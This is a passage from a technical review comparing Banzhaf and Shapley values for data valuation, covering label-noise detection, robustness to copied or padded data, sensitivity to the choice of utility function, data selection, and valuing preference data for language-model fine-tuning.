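In the first task, Wang and Jia rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and used them as the probabilities of drawing each point while training a network. If the scores are useful, this network should be more accurate than one trained on points drawn equally often.

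In the second task, they gave wrong labels to a random 10 per cent of the points and flagged the 10 per cent with the lowest scores. Because the two groups are the same size, the F1 score is the share of flagged points that are mislabelled. Random flagging would score about 0.10.

| Data set | Accuracy, Banzhaf weights | Accuracy, Shapley weights | Accuracy, equal weights | F1, Banzhaf | F1, Shapley | F1, best of the other methods |
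|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74.5% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 0.193 | 0.135 | 0.165 |
| FMNIST | 59.1% | 58.1% | 58.6% | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.2% | 63.5% | 60.9% | 0.220 | 0.152 | 0.086 |
| Click | 60.0% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 0.206 | 0.116 | 0.096 |
| Fraud | 92.3% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 0.470 | 0.650 | 0.590 |
| Creditcard | 66.0% | 65.4% | 63.2% | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| Vehicle | 81.4% | 80.8% | 79.1% | 0.450 | 0.410 | 0.430 |
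| Apsfail | 92.5% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 0.490 | 0.470 | 0.420 |
| Phoneme | 77.8% | 77.0% | 75.8% | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.236 |
| Wind | 83.2% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0.360 | 0.570 | 0.520 |
| Pol | 85.6% | 83.6% | 84.1% | 0.470 | 0.440 | 0.400 |
| CPU | 89.6% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 0.350 | 0.460 | 0.480 |
| 2DPlanes | 84.6% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 0.422 | 0.512 | 0.471 |

The other methods are the leave-one-out score and four versions of Beta Shapley, which were too numerically unstable to run on the first four data sets.

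In weighted training, the Banzhaf value had the best average accuracy on ten of the 13 data sets and tied with the Shapley value on 2DPlanes. A version of Beta Shapley beat it by 0.1 percentage points on Apsfail and 0.3 on CPU. Most of the leads were small. The median lead over Shapley weights was 0.7 points, and the lead over the runner-up was more than twice its standard error only on Click. The comparison with equal weights is more convincing. Banzhaf weights beat equal weights on all 13 data sets, by a median of 1.7 points, while Shapley weights beat them on seven and did worse on four.

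The results for detecting wrong labels are more mixed. The Banzhaf value was best on six of the 13 data sets, and Wang and Jia judged it the best overall. But its average F1 score is 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value did better on average on the four data sets with at least 1,000 points (0.19 versus 0.13) and worse on the nine smaller ones (0.39 versus 0.44).

A likely reason is that the Banzhaf value's estimator needs fewer trained models, which matters most when there are few per point. But the Banzhaf value is ahead mostly where neither method works well. On CIFAR-10, its F1 score of 0.22 means that about 44 of the 200 images it flagged had wrong labels, compared with 30 for the Shapley value and 20 for random flagging.

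### Copies and injected noise

Zhang and colleagues used their exact method for nearest-neighbour classifiers to compare the scores without training noise. They began with a small two-dimensional data set and k = 5. For the test examples they chose, three training points had non-zero leave-one-out scores. After they copied every training point once, all leave-one-out scores were zero, while most of the non-zero Banzhaf and Shapley values stayed non-zero.

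The earlier example with k = 1, in which only the second closest of three training points has the wrong label, shows how copying affects each score.

| Point | Leave-one-out, before and after copying | Banzhaf, before and after | Shapley, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 1, 0 | 3/4, 13/32 | 5/6, 5/12 |
| Second | 0, 0 | −1/4, −3/32 | −1/6, −1/12 |
| Third | 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/32 | 1/3, 1/6 |

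The figures after copying are for one copy, which has exactly half the original Shapley value. Copying shifts Banzhaf credit towards the closest point, because a random half of the doubled data is more likely to contain a point closer than the one being valued.

Contributors who are paid by score might copy only their own data. Suppose the owner of the third point submits it m times. The copies have a total Shapley value of m/(m + 2), the chance that one of them comes first in a random order. This rises from 1/3 for one copy to 4/5 for eight. Their total Banzhaf value is 1/4 × m/2^(m−1), which stays at 1/4 for two copies, as 2-efficiency requires, and falls to 1/64 for eight. So copying increases the owner's total under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf value. This result depends on k = 1, where a second copy adds nothing to the vote. With k = 5, each copy has its own vote, and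 2-efficiency only guarantees that two copies receive what a single point with two votes would.

Zhang and colleagues then added points with random labels in a corner of the data set, far from the test examples. The new points all had Banzhaf values of zero, and the Banzhaf values of the original points did not change, but the total Shapley value of the original points fell by more than 25 per cent.

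A rough calculation for k = 1 gives a similar loss. Suppose there are 100 original points and 100 noise points, all the noise points are farther from the test example, and half of them have the correct label by chance. In a random order, noise points affect the prediction only until the first original point arrives. A noise point comes first with probability 1/2, and in that case the prediction just before the first original point arrives is right about half the time. The noise points' Shapley values therefore add up to about 1/4. Because all the Shapley values must add up to a fixed amount, the original points lose the same 1/4. A noise point affects a Banzhaf value only if a random subset, which includes each point with probability 1/2, contains none of the 100 original points. The probability of this is about 1 in 10^30.

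This protects honest contributors from anyone who pads a data set with irrelevant records. It would not protect them from randomly labeled records close to the test examples, which would count in the vote under either value.

### Finding bad labels and repairing them

Zhang and colleagues also ran practical tests on 12 data sets. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring points first and measured the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which should fall quickly if the scores are good. The Banzhaf and Shapley values with a payoff of 0 or 1 were often the best. In another test, they started with a few random points and added the highest-scoring ones. The Banzhaf value was best or close to best on many data sets, but the game-theoretic methods all performed fairly similarly.

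The Banzhaf value did poorly at finding wrong labels in a test where Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 5 per cent of the points. When both values used a payoff of 0 or 1, the Banzhaf value's F1 score was lower than the Shapley value's on eight of the 12 data sets and equal to it on four, with averages of 0.17 and 0.21 respectively. A Shapley value with a softer payoff, the share of the k neighbours with the correct label, averaged 0.33, and random scores averaged 0.05.

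These figures rest on little data. Every recall figure (the share of wrong labels found) is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests that each came from only 22 mislabelled points. If so, the F1 gap of 0.09 between the Banzhaf value (0.09) and the Shapley value (0.18) on the data set Pol comes from three points. But the Banzhaf value never scores higher, so it is unlikely to have an advantage that was hidden by chance.

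The softer payoff is better at this task because a point whose label disagrees with its neighbours lowers the share of correct votes even when the majority outvotes it. With a payoff of 0 or 1, such a point gets a low score only if it can change the result. Zhang and colleagues argue that outvoted points do little harm, so checking them wastes an expert's time.

They tested this by switching the labels of the lowest-scoring points and remeasuring accuracy. Switching the first few points that the softer Shapley value picked often changed nothing, although many of them were mislabeled. Switching those that the Banzhaf value picked raised accuracy considerably, although not all of them were mislabeled. This helps if the aim is a better classifier. But changing a correct label to improve accuracy on particular test examples may fit the data to those examples, so anyone who tries this should measure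 the gain on fresh ones.

With the harder payoff, the Shapley value had much the same strengths as the Banzhaf value, so the choice of payoff mattered more in these tests than the choice between Banzhaf and Shapley weights.

### Who chooses the utility function?

Diehl and Wilson consider this a general weakness of semivalues. The axioms say how to share credit once everyone has agreed on a utility function, but they do not say which utility function to use. Analysts can define it in several reasonable ways that all lead to the same final model, yet each gives the data different scores. They studied three such choices, changing one at a time:

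- **Small training sets.** An analyst can decide that a model trained on very few points is worth no more than an untrained one. They varied the cut-off from zero to 10 per cent of the data.
- **The scale of the error.** For models that predict a quantity, they compared the mean squared error with its square root.
- **The cost of mistakes.** For classifiers, they used the rate of true positives minus r times the rate of false positives, with r = p/(1 − p). They varied p from 0.5 to 0.6, so r ran from 1 to 1.5.

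The second choice can change how the data are ranked, even though the squared error and its root always agree on which of two models is better. Suppose a model has a squared error of 64 when trained on record a alone and 81 when trained on record b alone. When the same third record is added to each, the errors are 16 and 4. Record a is better by 17 in the first comparison, and b is better by 12 in the second. With three records in total, the gap between the Banzhaf values of a and b is half the sum of these signed differences, so a is ahead by (17 − 12)/2 = 2.5. If we use the root instead, the errors are 8 and 9, then 4 and 2. Record a is then better by 1 and b by 2, so b is ahead by 0.5.

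Diehl and Wilson tested their choices on three classification and two regression tasks. They measured payouts only for the Shapley value, since its scores add up to the total. On a credit data set, changing the cut-off for small training sets could move the median record's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to 15 times the average.

When the cut-off for small sets changed, the Banzhaf ranking was much more stable than the Shapley ranking, as expected, because the Banzhaf value gives such sets almost no weight. When the error scale or the penalty for mistakes changed, the two rankings were about equally unstable. In every test, between 2 and 5 per cent of all points could move into or out of the lowest 10 per cent, which is up to half as many points as a user would discard by dropping the lowest tenth.

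Tamine and colleagues' results are more favourable to the Banzhaf value than the finding on the penalty for mistakes. When they replaced accuracy with the F1 score, their Banzhaf rankings usually changed less than their Shapley rankings. Both findings could be right, because the switch to F1 probably matters mainly for small training sets, while a higher penalty for false positives changes the utility of sets of every size.

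Diehl and Wilson use "gaming" to mean manipulation by whoever computes the scores. A dishonest valuator can try several defensible utility functions and publish the one that favours a chosen group. This takes little extra work. For example, suppose the utility is the true positive rate minus r times the false positive rate, where r sets how heavily false positives count. The same trained models give each group's value for both rates. By linearity, the group's total value is the first value minus r times the second, so the most favourable r is at one end of the allowed range. Contributors do not choose the utility function, so they have to rely on other tricks, such as copying their data.

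The leave-one-out ranking doesn't change with the error scale or the treatment of small sets, but it works poorly with copied data and training noise. Diehl and Wilson suggest agreeing on the utility function in advance or having regulators limit the choices. They also point out that an honest analyst could use the gaming methods to find which scores depend on arbitrary decisions.

The criticism matters most when one party pays another according to the scores. The Banzhaf value's resistance to irrelevant records is then of limited help if the payer can still choose how to count errors. A company cleaning its own data can choose the utility that matches its purpose, repeat the calculation with one or two others, and discard only the points that score badly each time.

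### Choosing which data to keep

Tian and colleagues compared keeping the highest-scoring points with keeping a random sample. On several ordinary data sets without added errors, choosing by Shapley value was sometimes no better than choosing at random, and they reported the same for the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value improved relative to random choice as they added wrong labels, up to 30 per cent. Such scores can separate bad data from good but are much less reliable for choosing among good data.

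Choosing the data points with the highest Banzhaf values can do worse than choosing at random, because good data points can duplicate one another. Suppose a model starts at 50 per cent accuracy. Adding either of two near-identical cat photographs raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, adding the other as well has no further effect, and adding a dog photograph always raises it by 10. Each cat photograph then has a Banzhaf value of 15 points and the dog photograph has 10. The two photographs with the highest values are the cats, which together give 80 per cent accuracy, while a cat and the dog give 90 per cent. A randomly chosen pair gives 87 per cent on average.

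The Shapley values in this example are also 15, 15 and 10. Any method that gives each point one number and keeps the highest-scoring points has the same problem, because a point's score does not change when the user picks a similar point. So Tian and colleagues' argument applies fully to the Banzhaf value.

A favourable guarantee for Shapley values also holds for Banzhaf values. It applies to utilities in which every point helps, but helps less as the data set grows. If no point's contribution ever shrinks by more than a fraction c, the set with the highest Shapley values achieves at least (1 − c)² of the best possible gain. The proof requires only that a point's score lie between its smallest and largest contributions, which is true of every semivalue, including the Banzhaf value. With c = 0.2, the guarantee is 64 per cent. In the example with the cats, c is 1, so the guarantee is zero.

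Their own method, NASH, gives each training point a separate score for each test example. It then picks points one at a time, and a point's score on a test example counts for less when the points already chosen have a high total score on that example. NASH reuses the same trained models, so it adds little computation.

Suppose the method chooses among the three photographs using 100 test examples. Each cat photograph scores 1/2 on the 30 examples that need a cat, and the dog scores 1 on the 10 that need a dog. If a total score of x on an example is worth 1 − e^(−2x), the first cat is worth 30 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 19.0 and the dog 10 × (1 − e^(−2)) = 8.6, so the method picks a cat first. The second cat would now add only 30 × (e^(−1) − e^(−2)) = 7.0, so the method picks the dog next. The 2 in the exponent is a setting the user must choose, and with a 1 the method would pick both cats. Tian and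 colleagues report good results over a wide range of settings.

NASH improved selection with both Banzhaf and Shapley scores. With NASH, both did better than the leave-one-out score, and the Shapley value did best overall. These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that adding the highest-scoring points worked well without any such correction. However, they started from a random set, which may already have covered much of what choosing by score alone would miss.

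### Language models

Most of the evidence on language models concerns the Shapley value. Tian and colleagues selected data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. They used BERT, an early language model, and Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. The tasks were judging film reviews, recognising paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence implies another, with about 2,500 to 8,500 training examples each. Shapley scores beat several methods that need less computation on some tasks, and NASH did better than Shapley scores on all of them.

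Fine-tuning such a model thousands of times just to score its data is impractical. Tian and colleagues therefore used an existing method that estimates what the model would have learned from any subset by comparing how the subset's examples would change the model's parameters. These estimates could in principle give Banzhaf values too. But the method also saves time by adding points in a random order and assuming that, once their contributions become small, the remaining points contribute nothing. The Banzhaf value mostly measures what a point adds to subsets containing about half of the others. In a data set of 8,500 examples, contributions probably become small long before that size, so this shortcut would remove most of what the Banzhaf value measures.

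*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* values whole data sets instead of single examples. Developers train language models on preference data, which consist of pairs of responses to a prompt with the better one marked. These data come from several sources, and each source is a player. Ten sources form 1,023 non-empty coalitions, and the obvious method trains a model for each.

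The paper reduces this to one model per source, for a family of training methods that adjust the probability a model gives to one response compared with another. If training on each source reaches its exact optimum, and the model trains on the sources one after another, their effects on the logarithm of a response's probability simply add up. For any coalition S, up to a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt,

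log-probability under S = log-probability under the original model + the sum over the sources in S of the change that each source causes alone

Ten trained models are then enough to score all the coalitions. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the paper also checks the formula against models trained on several sources in turn. It then calculates Shapley values using several reward models, which are programs that grade responses, and finds that a source's value depends on the reward model used. Diehl and Wilson criticise this kind of dependence on utility, and here the sources might expect payment.

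The paper does not calculate Banzhaf values, although it notes that the reconstruction is not specific to the Shapley value. Anyone with the utilities of all the coalitions could average them with equal weights instead. Pham and colleagues also state their formula for predicted accuracies for every semivalue, including the Banzhaf value. These extensions are mathematically sound, but they do not show whether Banzhaf scores would pick out better preference data.

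Adding up the sources' effects leads back to voting if the utility is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the better response a higher probability than the worse one. For one pair, the original model might favour the worse response by 1.0 on the log scale, while three sources shift the balance towards the better one by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Any two sources are enough to make the better response more probable, but a single source is not, so this is majority voting among three players. Each source has a Banzhaf value of 1/2 for the pair and a Shapley value of 1/3. Other pairs give other weighted voting games, in which a source has a negative weight if it shifts the balance towards the worse response. A source's overall score is its average over all the pairs.
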